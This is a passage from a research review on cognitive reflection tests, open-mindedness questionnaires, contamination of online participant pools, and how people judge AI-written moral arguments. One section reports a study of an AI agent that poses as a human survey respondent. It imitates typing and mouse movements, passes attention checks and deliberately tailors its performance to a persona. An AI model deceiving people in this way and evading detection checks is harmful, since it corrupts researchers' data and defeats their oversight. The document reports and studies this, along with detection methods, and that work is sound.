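Even where the correlation is real, it may not arise the way the dual-process theory suggests. If people reach utilitarian judgments by correcting a first impression, then puzzles with a tempting wrong answer should predict those judgments better than puzzles without one. Baron and colleagues tested this with new puzzles that had no tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost 96 cents together and the bat costs 2 cents more than the ball. The ball costs 47 cents, and hardly anyone would jump to 94. Puzzles like this predicted moral judgments and AOT scores about as well as puzzles with a tempting wrong answer.

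The time people spent on the puzzles was about as good a predictor as the number they got right. In the third study, accuracy had almost no correlation with the utilitarian questionnaire (.03), but time spent correlated .25. Baron and colleagues conclude that the CRT predicts moral judgment because it measures how carefully people approach a problem from the start. They also found in earlier work that, when someone is equally likely to give either answer to a dilemma, the utilitarian answer takes no longer, although it should if it requires an extra step.

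A 2019 study by Bago and De Neys, described in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026), found that people can arrive at utilitarian answers intuitively, even in emotionally difficult dilemmas. When killing one person would save five, concern for the five and aversion to killing the one may come to mind at once and compete. An earlier paper, *Dual processes and moral conflict*, presents evidence that people who give deontological answers are also intuitively sensitive to utilitarian considerations.

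*Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports an experiment in which people thought about the reasons for their choices. This made them more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences.

### Open-mindedness and religion

AOT correlates much more strongly with religious belief than the CRT does with utilitarian judgment. In their fourth study, Baron and colleagues asked participants whether morality comes from God or can be worked out by thinking. Belief that it comes from God correlated −.61 with AOT. Another group found a correlation of −.70 with a similar measure.

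These figures startled Stanovich and Toplak, whose own studies had consistently found correlations of only −.25 to −.40 with religiosity. They noticed that the other researchers had used short questionnaires in which a large share of the items asked whether people should revise their beliefs in response to evidence. Such items made up four of the eight in Baron and colleagues' version and five of the seven in the one that produced the −.70, but only 10 of the 41 in Stanovich's older questionnaire.

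The word "belief" is a problem in these items because a religious person may take it to mean her faith, which she doesn't expect to revise. A secular person is more likely to think of something trivial, so he gets a higher score even if he would be just as unwilling to revise his political views. In an experiment, Stanovich and Toplak found that the word lowered religious people's scores in particular.

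They had written many of these items themselves, and they admit they might have noticed the problem sooner if their team had not been entirely secular. They had borrowed other items from a personality questionnaire, including one that lowered the scores of people who look to religious authorities for moral guidance. No item lowered the scores of people who rely on a secular authority, such as a university bioethicist.

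In *On the belief that beliefs should change according to evidence*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of the wording. They randomly gave 539 Americans one of two nearly identical eight-item questionnaires, one asking about "beliefs" and the other about "opinions".

| Correlation of AOT with | "Beliefs" | "Opinions" |
|---|---|---|
| Religious belief | −.42 | −.20 |
| Traditional moral values | −.37 | −.17 |
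| Conservative opinions | −.55 | −.36 |

Changing "beliefs" to "opinions" in the scale's wording reduced the variation that AOT shared with religious belief from about 18 percent to 4 percent. It also raised people's open-mindedness scores. With "beliefs", 43 percent scored at or below the middle of the scale, compared with 20 percent with "opinions".

The lower figures may not be the true ones, because the new wording may ask a slightly different question. Pennycook and colleagues point out that people may regard opinions as matters of taste and beliefs as matters of fact. But the old wording can give badly misleading results. Baron and colleagues' correlation of −.61 becomes −.82 after correction for chance error in the two measures, which would make being religious almost the same thing as being closed-minded. Stanovich and Toplak estimate the real correlation at −.20 to −.30.

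### Open-mindedness and politics

Removing the word "belief" from questionnaires on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) weakens the trait's link with politics less than its link with religion. According to Stanovich and Toplak, in *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, AOT still correlates .20 to .40 with liberal or left-wing views when the word is avoided. In their own sample of about 680 Americans, AOT correlated .356 with liberal ideology and .269 with political party, with Democrats scoring higher than Republicans and independents. AOT correlated more strongly with liberal views on social issues than on economic ones.

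A correlation of .356 means that the more open-minded of two people would be the more liberal one about 62 percent of the time. This correlation is as strong as the one between students' SAT scores and their performance on the Argument Evaluation Test.

Stanovich and Toplak wanted to know whether their questionnaire was just an indirect measure of liberalism, so they looked for cases where open-mindedness and liberalism predicted different results. Liberals scored lower than conservatives on right-wing authoritarianism but higher on left-wing authoritarianism. People who scored as more open-minded on the questionnaire scored lower on both (correlations of −.47 and −.20).

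People who score high on AOT don't simply agree with whatever liberals believe. Some claims appealed to liberals but not to them. For example, agreement that Donald Trump's campaign staged the attempt on his life in July 2024 correlated .34 with liberalism and −.15 with AOT. For the claim that prestigious universities conspire to keep out minority students, the correlations were .24 and −.21. The researchers deliberately chose claims likely to appeal to liberals, so the results don't show whether AOT protects people equally well against dubious conservative claims.

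### Better thinking or a flaw in the measures?

If careful thinking leads people to better moral views, a correlation between a trait and a moral view is evidence about which view is better supported. If the trait and the view are correlated for some other reason, the correlation is a confound, and selecting people for the trait also favors people who hold the view, without good reason.

The argument that these correlations are evidence about which views are correct starts with questions that have known answers. Stanovich and Toplak found that actively open-minded thinking (AOT) correlated .36 with how well people told real conspiracies from false ones, compared with .21 for liberalism. Pennycook and colleagues found that people who thought evidence should change their minds agreed more with scientists, even on issues such as genetically modified food. If the same habits help people reach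 sound conclusions on these questions, they might also do so in ethics. Patil and colleagues make the more limited claim that utilitarian judgments deserve less suspicion if they come from deliberation than if they come from indifference to suffering.

Nobody can check moral views the way they can check whether a conspiracy was real, so reflective people's success on factual questions is only indirect evidence about their moral views. Byrd and Conway's results also make it hard to say which moral view reflection supports. If the CRT had consisted of syllogisms from the start, researchers might have concluded that reflective people care more about both outcomes and rules.

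Religious teaching could also produce the correlations. Baron and colleagues suggest that some people learn as part of their religion not to question moral rules, which makes them less utilitarian and lowers their AOT scores. Their figures fit this explanation well. If AOT and the utilitarian questionnaire were connected only through the belief that morality comes from God, their correlation should equal the product of their separate correlations with that belief. After correction for chance error, that product is .82 × .81, or .66, and the actual correlation was .68.

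The explanation fits the CRT less well. The same calculation predicts a correlation of .32 between the CRT and the questionnaire, but the corrected correlation was .58. The study had only 96 participants, and its AOT questionnaire used the word "belief", which probably exaggerated the role of religion. Even so, religion seems to explain only part of why reflective people gave more utilitarian answers.

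Experiments have so far provided little support for the idea that reflection changes people's views. Byrd (2025), in *Reflection-Philosophy Order Effects and Correlations Across Samples*, tested people from four sources on 10 philosophical thought experiments. Taking a reflection test first didn't change their answers, but people who did the thought experiments first scored better on the reflection test. Thinking about philosophy may therefore make people more reflective, as well as the other way round.

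People form their moral views over years, so these experiments, which lasted minutes, couldn't detect gradual changes in them. Baron and colleagues think that utilitarians have usually adopted their approach before they enter the laboratory, and that open-minded questioning may lead many people to it. The evidence shows that wording inflates the link between AOT and religion, but not why the remaining correlations exist.

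Choosing evaluators by their scores on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) would be a problem whether or not high scorers hold better moral views. Evaluators rate how well reasons support a conclusion, and a person can hold the better moral view and still give too much credit to bad arguments for it. Open-minded people favour their own side about as much as others do. If they are also more liberal, selecting by AOT will change which side's arguments benefit from that bias.

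## What cognitive reflection tests measure in online participant pools

People can solve the puzzles on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) without ever doubting a first answer. They may be quick at arithmetic, remember the solution from an earlier study or ask a chatbot. Researchers find these possibilities hardest to rule out online, where nobody watches people take the test. The CRT may still look like a safer way to choose evaluators than a questionnaire on open-mindedness, because nobody can do well on it just by agreeing with the right statements.

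### Reflection, arithmetic and intelligence

In the second CRT problem, 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, and the question is how long 100 machines would take to make 100. The answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in that time, but the tempting answer is 100. In the third, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. It covers half the lake on day 47, though many people say day 24.

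Sinayev and Peters (2015) point out in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* that people need numerical ability as well as reflection to solve these problems. Someone may notice that the ball can't cost 10 cents and still fail to work out that it costs 5.

If people often noticed that the tempting answer was wrong but couldn't work out the right one, they would give a variety of wrong answers. Stieger and Reips (2016), in *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test*, gave the test to 2,272 German-speaking volunteers. On the bat-and-ball problem, 68 percent gave the tempting answer, 28 percent gave the right one and only 2 percent gave any other answer. On the other two problems, 10 and 8 percent gave some other wrong answer. So few people seem to reject the tempting answer and then fail to find the right one. But people who are weak at arithmetic may also be less likely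 to notice that the tempting answer is wrong.

*Cognitive reflection, cognitive intelligence, and cognitive abilities* (Otero, Salgado and Moscoso, 2022) pooled earlier studies, with up to 20,307 people in a single comparison. Intelligence and numerical ability together accounted for 69 percent of the variation in cognitive reflection, and the researchers found no evidence that reflection is a separate ability.

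Single studies give much lower figures. In four samples that Bialek and Pennycook (2017) analysed in *The cognitive reflection test is robust to multiple exposures*, CRT scores correlated between .34 and .42 with numeracy, so the two shared less than a fifth of their variation. The pooled figure is higher partly because it combines two abilities and because meta-analyses of this kind usually correct for chance error. In Bialek and Pennycook's samples, the test's reliability averaged .62 among people new to it, so chance accounted for 38 percent of the variation in their scores. If the two abilities explain 69 percent of the rest, they account for 43 percent of the total, leaving 19 percent for reflection and any other lasting differences between people.

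How useful this remainder is depends on the task. Salgado, Otero and Moscoso (2019), in *Cognitive reflection and general mental ability as predictors of job performance*, found that reflection predicted grades and job performance about as well as general mental ability did, but that adding reflection to ability improved prediction only slightly. Reflection may add more when a task has a tempting wrong answer. In the experiment with syllogisms about cats, a reflective style predicted resistance to belief bias even after the researchers accounted for ability.

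### Right answers without a correction

A person can solve the bat-and-ball problem without having to override a tempting wrong answer. When researchers ask people to think aloud as they solve such problems, many of those who succeed start on the right line of reasoning straight away. This is compatible with the crossed-out "10 cents" that Frederick saw on his respondents' papers, and with evidence that most successful solvers know what the tempting answer is, because a person can notice that answer without ever believing it.

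This may not matter much for choosing evaluators. People who judged everyday arguments correctly also tended to move the mouse straight to the right answer, and puzzles without a tempting wrong answer predicted moral judgments about as well as the CRT did. People with high scores may simply be those who understand a problem properly, whether at once or on a second look.

Thomson and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test*, introduced the CRT-2, a four-item version that tries to remove the arithmetic, because the original overlaps with numeracy and many participants already know it. A typical verbal puzzle asks what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second place. The intuitive answer is "first", but the correct answer is "second".

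Verbal puzzles don't isolate reflection either. Otero and colleagues found no separate reflection factor in verbal or numerical versions, and the two gave similar results. Participants can also still recognize verbal puzzles as trick questions, as Haigh (2016) notes in *Has the Standard Cognitive Reflection Test Become a Victim of Its Own Success?* He suggests using syllogisms with believable but invalid conclusions, since these look less like riddles.

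### Higher scores among people who know the test

Haigh was mainly concerned that the original puzzles had become too famous. He recruited 142 volunteers through social media and research websites, and 51 percent said they had seen at least one of the puzzles. Of those who had, 62 percent solved all three, compared with 29 percent of the others. Stieger and Reips found that 45 percent of their participants had done the test or something similar. Their participants answered on paper and didn't come from an online pool, so familiarity is also a problem offline.

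| Average score out of 3 | People analysed | New to the test | Had seen it before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haigh | 142 | 1.48 | 2.36 |
| Stieger and Reips | 2,137 | 1.21 | 1.65 |
| Bialek and Pennycook | 2,494 | 1.02 | 1.65 |

In Stieger and Reips's study, people who had seen the cognitive reflection test before scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than people who hadn't. They were also younger and better educated, so the difference doesn't show that seeing the test raises scores.

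Meyer, Zhou and Frederick (2018), in *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test*, avoided this problem by tracking the same 14,053 workers over time on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small tasks for pay. Some took the test as many as 25 times. On average, the workers solved only 0.024 more problems with each attempt.

The other studies found a much larger difference because they relied on people's memories of whether they had seen the puzzles. Among workers known to have seen all three puzzles before, those who said they had seen none averaged 1.10, while those who remembered all three averaged 1.97. People who are good at the puzzles are evidently better at remembering them. Haigh recommends that researchers control for reported exposure, but doing so could remove some of the differences in skill they want to measure.

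The figure of 0.024 probably understates the effect of a first exposure, since many workers had seen the puzzles before Meyer and colleagues began tracking them. Among 206 people who were probably new to the test and took it twice, the average score rose from 1.17 to 1.28, a bigger gain but still only an eighth of the difference Haigh found.

### Remembered answers

Some people answer cognitive reflection tests from memory. *Upon Repeated Reflection* (Woike, 2019) reports three studies with 3,660 MTurk workers. In the first, some workers read the usual bat-and-ball problem but had to give the price of the bat. Only 21 percent gave the correct answer, $1.05. Most gave a price for the ball, usually the incorrect 10 cents. In another version, the bat cost $1.00, so the ball cost 10 cents, but 13 percent answered 5 cents, the correct answer to the usual problem. They had completed far more tasks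 on the site than those who answered correctly.

In the second study, 700 workers solved the original problems and then three versions with new numbers, such as a golden bat and ball that cost $5,000 together. The average score was 1.93 on the original problems and 1.60 on the new ones. The new version predicted other measures slightly better. It correlated .30 with self-rated numerical skill, compared with .24 for the original, and .38 with financial literacy, compared with .34. The difference for financial literacy narrowly missed statistical significance.

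Most of the fall in scores came from the lily pad problem. Woike had also changed that question from half the lake to a quarter, which takes an extra step, so memory doesn't explain the whole fall. Scores on the two versions of the test correlated .84, so people ranked in much the same order on both.

Average scores can differ greatly between pools. A score of 2 would be close to average among Woike's MTurk workers but near the top of a commercial panel tested in the same year. The 1,238 people in that panel averaged 0.45, and 72 percent of them solved none of the problems.

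### When the ranking survives

Higher scores don't necessarily make the test less useful. Bialek and Pennycook compared people who had seen the CRT with people who hadn't, using 17 other measures, including numeracy, religious belief and resistance to common reasoning errors. In 23 comparisons, the CRT never predicted significantly worse among the experienced group, and it predicted significantly better in three. However, most had seen it no more than three times, and none of the measures tested how well people judge arguments.

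Average scores can rise without harm in some cases but not in others. Suppose four people take a six-puzzle test, and their sensitivity to argument quality (d′) rises in step with their scores.

| Person | Sensitivity | First attempt | Everyone gains 1 | Everyone gains 3, up to the maximum | Only A learns the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 0.8 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
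| C | 1.0 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| D | 1.2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Average score | | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.25 | 3.5 |
| Correlation with sensitivity | | 1.00 | 1.00 | .94 | −.20 |

If everyone gains one point, the order stays the same. If everyone gains three, C and D both reach the maximum and the test can no longer separate them. If only A learns the answers, the average is the same as when everyone gains one point, but A, the worst judge, now ranks first. The average therefore doesn't show whether the test still ranks people correctly.

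Repeated exposure seems mostly harmless in the MTurk data. People missed 90 percent of the problems they had missed the time before and solved 95 percent of those they had solved. Almost all the improvement came from people who kept spending time on the problems. Woike describes a more demanding test by Raoelison and De Neys, who gave 62 people 50 versions of the bat-and-ball problem in one experiment. Thirty-eight got it wrong from start to finish, and only 10 improved.

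Meyer and colleagues argue that even someone who looks up the solutions and goes from 0 to 3 on a retest has shown curiosity and patience, and so may deserve the higher score. Their data on self-reported SAT scores give this little support. The 11 people who went from 0 to 3 averaged 1147, which is closer to the average for people who scored 0 both times (1104) than for people who scored 3 both times (1302). The 61 people who went from 2 to 3 averaged 1323. Small gains may therefore reflect ability while jumps from 0 to 3 may not, although 11 people are too few to be sure.

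These participants also had little reason to cheat. In Woike's third study, only 8 percent of the workers who knew the bat-and-ball problem had ever been offered money for solving it. If a high score led to well-paid work as an evaluator, many more people might look up the answers, which would help the least able people most.

### Answers from a language model

Participants can still use a chatbot to solve CRT puzzles whose numbers have been changed. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people puzzles adapted from the CRT and let them consult an AI assistant that they had secretly set to give right or wrong answers. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), people who consulted the assistant scored 25 percentage points above those working alone when it was right and 15 points below when it was wrong. People with lower need for cognition and lower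 fluid intelligence were more likely to adopt its answers.

Uneven gains like this can make a test much worse at ranking people. Suppose a reflective person can solve 80 percent of the puzzles alone and an unreflective person can solve 20 percent. Both use an assistant that is always right, on puzzles chosen at random, but the reflective person uses it for a quarter of the puzzles and the unreflective person for three quarters. They then score 85 and 80 percent, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 5.

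Longer reasoning tests have the same weakness. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes people who used ChatGPT on 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They solved about three more problems than an earlier group did without it.

Shaw and Nave supplied the assistant, so their experiment doesn't show how often people use one when none is provided. In a survey of about 800 people on the research platform Prolific, nearly a third said they had used a language model in some of their survey work, according to Stanford's Graduate School of Business. The survey asked about written answers, and people may use AI more or less often for puzzles. AI use is also harder to detect on puzzles, because a typed "5" looks the same whether a person or a model worked it out, while a paragraph may contain signs that a model wrote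 it.

A program can also replace the participant. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an agent that completes surveys on its own and imitates human typing, typos and mouse movements. It failed only 10 of 6,000 attention checks (questions meant to catch careless respondents) and solved all the standard logic puzzles. It also answered the need-for-cognition questionnaire consistently, including the reverse-scored items, so switching from puzzles to questionnaires wouldn't keep such agents out.

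The agent also adjusted its performance to the person it was imitating. It named 95.5 percent of American state capitals when imitating someone with a postgraduate degree, but 30 percent when imitating someone who hadn't finished high school. When Westwood set tasks that are easy for a model but hard for most people, such as reciting the Constitution, the agent declined 97.7 percent of them.

### How common the agents are

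Westwood showed what an agent can do but did not establish how many are in use. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing a single survey is much easier than staying on a platform that checks identities and tracks accounts over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

Two studies have since tried to estimate how common AI agents are in online samples. Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, tested 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. They flagged 11 to 16 percent of respondents on MTurk and at most 1 percent on any other platform, and the flagged responses looked more like those of older kinds of bots than those of language models. They also found people using AI to help with answers, particularly on difficult or open-ended questions. In a trial,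 the detector they used had correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. But Prolific built the detector and paid for the study, and Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports Westwood's objection that outside researchers can't check the detector.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found higher rates with different tests. About 6 percent of respondents failed on Prolific, 10 percent on CloudResearch and 40 percent on MTurk, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Some of the respondents who failed were probably people, since 2.4 percent of those the researchers tested in person also failed. If the tests caught every agent and wrongly flagged people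 at that rate, agents made up about 4 percent of respondents on Prolific and 39 percent on MTurk. The two studies report different rates for the better platforms, but both suggest that an unsupervised test on MTurk is now a poor way to find good reasoners.

### Remedies

Prolific's *How do I prevent AI generated responses in my study* cites research in which explicitly asking participants not to use AI, and explaining why, reduced AI use from 10.9 to 7.1 percent. Disabling copy and paste or showing text as an image also reduced it, and a combination of measures nearly halved it. Blocking copy and paste and using images suit long texts better than the CRT, because anyone can retype the bat-and-ball problem in a few seconds. They also wouldn't stop an agent like Westwood's, which can interpret images.

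Choosing a platform carefully seems to matter more. Gordon and colleagues found that panels recruiting their own members gave better data than marketplaces that resell access to other panels. The difference was several times larger than the effect of agents or AI-assisted answers, because much of the poor data came from people. A platform that recruits its own members can keep out careless respondents and crude bots, but an attentive member with a chatbot open in another window would still get through.

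The most direct remedy is supervision, in person or over video. Westwood suggests that researchers may have to return to student samples and recruiting people by postal address. For a test that takes a few minutes, a supervisor could at least make sure that participants work alone. Researchers would still need unfamiliar puzzles, because a supervisor can't tell whether someone remembers the answer.

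## How people judge moral arguments written by AI systems

When people don't know who wrote a piece of moral reasoning, they tend to rate an AI system's work at least as highly as a human's. It is much less clear whether they can tell when the AI's reasoning is bad, because most experiments comparing the two had no criterion for the quality of the reasoning.

### Students, a newspaper columnist and a language model

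*Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment in which 286 American adults read ten pairs of short passages. Each passage explained why an action, such as holding a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. A student in an introductory philosophy course had written one passage in each pair, and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed, had written the other. For each pair, participants picked the passage whose author seemed more intelligent, more trustworthy and so on, or said they had no preference.

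Over the ten pairs, the average participant picked GPT-4 as the more intelligent author three more times than they picked the student, and agreed more with GPT-4 two more times than with the student. GPT-4 and the student did not differ significantly in how compassionate or biased they seemed. Only seven people guessed that an AI had written some of the passages.

The students were beginners, although the researchers had chosen the best answers from a class of 68. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared AI with an expert in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 people rated a GPT model's moral explanations slightly above those of ordinary people. Another 900 rated advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher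 Kwame Anthony Appiah. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cautions in *Scientific American* that such findings should be taken with "a grain of salt" because the column's questions are so difficult.

Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, also used Appiah's column but recruited some expert judges. They showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would copy his style, and they used only dilemmas published after the model's release. When people chose the more useful of two unlabelled pieces of advice, online participants preferred GPT-4's 59.6 percent of the time, academics and clergy with expertise in ethics 55.5 percent, and MBA students 51.3 percent. Only the online participants' preference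 differed significantly from an even split. Just 11 experts took part, so the true rate at which experts prefer GPT-4's advice could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three quarters.

Readers also respond to who they think the author is. In the main experiment by Meincke and colleagues, 642 participants chose the AI's advice 53.7 percent of the time when it was unlabelled and 46.8 percent when labels showed the source. The advice was the same, so the labels alone lowered the AI's share by about seven percentage points. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, likewise found that people agreed less with judgments they believed an AI had written, whoever the real author was. That result is harder to interpret, because people may have guessed "AI" when they disliked a judgment.

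### When AI advice changes people's minds

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested whether AI advice changes people's opinions about everyday moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a man has promised to sell his uncle a laptop for $200 and then finds he could get $300 for it online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for each side. In the first experiment, 189 British participants moved towards the side the advice supported, and they moved about as far whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a philosopher.

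In the second experiment, 490 people first asked an AI adviser their own questions. The researchers had instructed the adviser to give some of them useless answers. It told one person to deal with lazy teammates through daily sessions of interpretive dance. People rated the bad adviser as much less trustworthy than the good one, but its later advice on a dilemma changed their opinions about as much.

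The third experiment, with 663 people, is the only one of these studies that varied the quality of the reasons for a single conclusion. All participants read a recommendation to take the selfish option. One group got plausible reasons, another got a neutral restatement of the dilemma in place of reasons, and a third got absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and resent a low price. Without any reasons, the recommendation moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option on a 100-point scale. Plausible reasons made no significant difference. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points the other way.

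Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow advice if it "seems good enough". The experiment could have missed a small benefit of good reasons, but Krügel and colleagues, who used a dilemma about sacrificing a life, also found that adding a justification made ChatGPT's advice no more persuasive. When asked directly, though, participants in the third experiment said that the plausible advice was better justified than the advice without reasons. They noticed the difference in quality, but it had little effect on their opinions, so researchers who measure only changes of opinion may underestimate people's sensitivity to it.

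Tamura and colleagues asked 56 students and 74 adults aged 65 or over in Japan to judge two trolley dilemmas, one about pulling a switch and one about pushing a man off a footbridge. Each person then read counterarguments to both of their answers, written by GPT-4o. About 32 percent reversed their judgment about the switch and 37 percent about the footbridge. Older adults reversed more often than students on the switch (39 percent against 23), but across both dilemmas the age difference fell just short of statistical significance. Age was also hard to separate from familiarity with language models, since 84 percent of the students had used one before and only 12 percent of the older adults had.

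General trust in AI didn't predict who would reverse their answer. People were more likely to reverse if they had found the dilemma difficult and, in the switch dilemma, if they had been less confident in their first answer. In the footbridge dilemma, people with lower intelligence scores reversed more often. This doesn't show that they were worse judges, because nobody had established whether the counterarguments were good. Intelligent people can usually think of more reasons for their own side, so those with higher scores may have been better at defending their first answer.

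### The missing evidence on the four traits

None of these studies reports how cognitive reflection, need for cognition, actively open-minded thinking or numeracy relates to people's judgments of AI-written moral arguments. The table shows which reader characteristics the researchers did analyse.

| Study | People | Characteristics analysed |
|---|---|---|
| Aharoni and colleagues | 286 | Age, education, politics and use of AI, but only as predictors of spotting the AI's passages |
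| Dillion and colleagues | 501 and 900 | None reported |
| Meincke and colleagues | 186 and 642 | Expertise in ethics |
| Landes and colleagues | 189, 490 and 663 | None reported |
| Garcia and colleagues | 230 | Beliefs about who wrote each text |
| Tamura and colleagues | 130 | Age, intelligence, trust in AI, use of AI, confidence and perceived difficulty |

The closest result on numeracy is that older adults who reversed their footbridge judgment scored lower on the arithmetic part of the intelligence test (14.0 against 15.7). But they also scored lower on eight of the other nine parts, including vocabulary, so numerical skill in particular probably wasn't the reason. Any claim that one of the four traits helps people judge AI-written moral arguments is therefore extrapolated from research on other kinds of argument.

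### Approval without a criterion

Most of these experiments measure approval. Suppose two readers each prefer the AI's passage in eight pairs out of ten, one because its reasons are better and the other because it reads more smoothly. Their scores are the same, so researchers can't tell which reader is the better judge without an independent standard of argument quality.

The two explanations are hard to separate in the passages about the gunman. The student wrote that the man had robbed "a hard-working person", although the scenario doesn't mention the victim's job. GPT-4 wrote that the man had violated the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy. A careful reader could prefer GPT-4's passage because it sticks closer to the facts, while a careless reader could prefer it because "personal autonomy" sounds learned. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published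 reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the preference to style. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that their participants judged the substance of the advice and the quality of the writing together.

People's approval of a conclusion also makes their ratings of the argument hard to interpret. In the first experiment by Landes and colleagues, people rated the quality of the unselfish advice at 79 out of 100 and the selfish advice at 39, although the same model had written both to the same length. The selfish reasons may have been worse, or people may have rated them lower because they disliked the conclusion.

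Some faults can't be seen in a single answer. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that language models tended to answer "no" to moral questions more often than "yes", even when the situations were logically identical. A reader who sees only one fluent "no" can't know that the model might also have said "no" to the opposite question. Maier, one of the researchers, warns that people can find advice compelling even when it isn't sound.

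### Planting an invalid step

Researchers can create a criterion for argument quality without deciding which moral view is correct. For example, they can take a sound text and break a single inference in it.

A surgeon drops an instrument, and replacing it keeps her patient under anaesthetic for ten extra minutes. The patient is unharmed. Patients at this hospital can ask on admission to be told about harmless mistakes, but the form recording his choice is missing. Should she tell him?

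> She should tell him. A nurse who read the forms remembers that every patient over sixty on the ward asked to hear about harmless mistakes. This patient is on the ward and over sixty, so he asked to hear about them. The news may worry him, and it won't change his treatment. But he has already decided he would rather know, and his surgeon should respect that.

In the flawed version, only the second sentence is different:

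> A nurse who read the forms remembers that every patient on the ward who asked to hear about harmless mistakes was over sixty.

If the nurse is right, the first version shows that the patient asked to know, but the second doesn't. If only three of ten patients over sixty on the ward asked, for example, he could be one of the other seven. This flaw matters because the rest of the argument depends on his having asked.

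Both versions use the same words and reach the same conclusion, so if people rate the first version higher, they must be responding to the reasoning rather than to length or vocabulary. Each rater should see only one version of a case, because seeing both would reveal the flaw. Researchers can calculate each rater's d′ over many cases, half of them flawed. They should also ask raters to identify the faulty step. Some cases need to argue for keeping quiet, so that, as with the syllogisms about cover-ups, people on both sides see the same number of flaws in arguments they agree with.

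Planting invalid inferences in a text tests only whether people notice them. A text can contain no invalid inference and still be poor moral reasoning because it ignores something important, such as how fragile a patient is. A rater who only checks whether each sentence follows from the one before it could score perfectly and never notice the omission. Raters who expect planted errors may also read more suspiciously than they would in ordinary work.

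### Strong and weak reasons for the same conclusion

Researchers can also write separate arguments for one conclusion, some strong, such as the point about follow-up treatment, and some weak, such as the attack on surgeons' motives. The weak arguments can then have flaws other than invalid steps, such as irrelevant reasons and unsupported predictions.

The weak arguments have to be tempting. Hardly anyone will fall for a resentful laptop, so that item can't separate good judges from average ones. The researchers also have to vary style independently of quality, by writing some of the strong arguments clumsily and some of the weak ones smoothly. Imagine a rater who gives these scores:

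| | Smooth | Clumsy |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 5 | 4 |
| Weak | 4 | 3 |

If argument quality and writing style each change a reader's ratings by one point, a study that showed her only smoothly written strong arguments and clumsily written weak ones would find a two-point gap between them. Researchers would then credit her with twice her actual sensitivity to argument quality.

If a panel of experts decides which arguments are strong, the usual problems of discarded borderline cases and shared mistakes remain.

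### False premises

A third kind of item contains a factual error. Suppose a text argues that a doctor should prescribe antibiotics to a patient who is begging for them, because they will help him recover. This premise is true if the patient has bacterial pneumonia but false if he has a cold, in which case the argument fails even though its logic hasn't changed. People who disagree about how far doctors should defer to patients can still agree that antibiotics don't treat colds.

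Such items test knowledge as well as judgment. A rater who has never learned the difference between bacteria and viruses will miss the error however well she reasons, while a pharmacist will catch it with little reasoning. Letting raters look things up makes the test more like real evaluation work, but it also lets them ask a chatbot to evaluate the text. Raters may also treat every error as equally serious. Getting the year of a medical discovery wrong should hardly affect a rating, so researchers need some items with trivial errors to see whether raters can tell which facts the conclusion depends on. Such items also leave out the many moral disputes that persist when everyone agrees on the facts.

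### Expert checklists

All of these methods require researchers to write or alter texts. With expert checklists like those in MoReBench, researchers can score an AI system's answers without changing them. They could collect several answers to one scenario, score each against the checklist and see whether a rater's scores put them in a similar order. The answers should reach different conclusions, so that a rater can't do well just by rewarding the conclusion she prefers.

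Checklists work best for considerations that an answer either mentions or leaves out. It is harder to write a point that captures how well the considerations fit together. An answer might mention a patient's wishes, anxiety and trust in the hospital, and then reach a conclusion that depends on none of them. A checklist also gives no credit for a good point that its author didn't think of, so a rater who recognizes one will appear mistaken. Zhu and Lazar found that scores can also depend on how the points are worded, so a rater who disagrees with a checklist may be right.

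### Are trained philosophers safer judges?

Two of these methods rely on experts to set the standard, and developers might also hire philosophers as raters. This would be risky if philosophers' moral judgments depend on irrelevant details, such as the order in which they read two cases.

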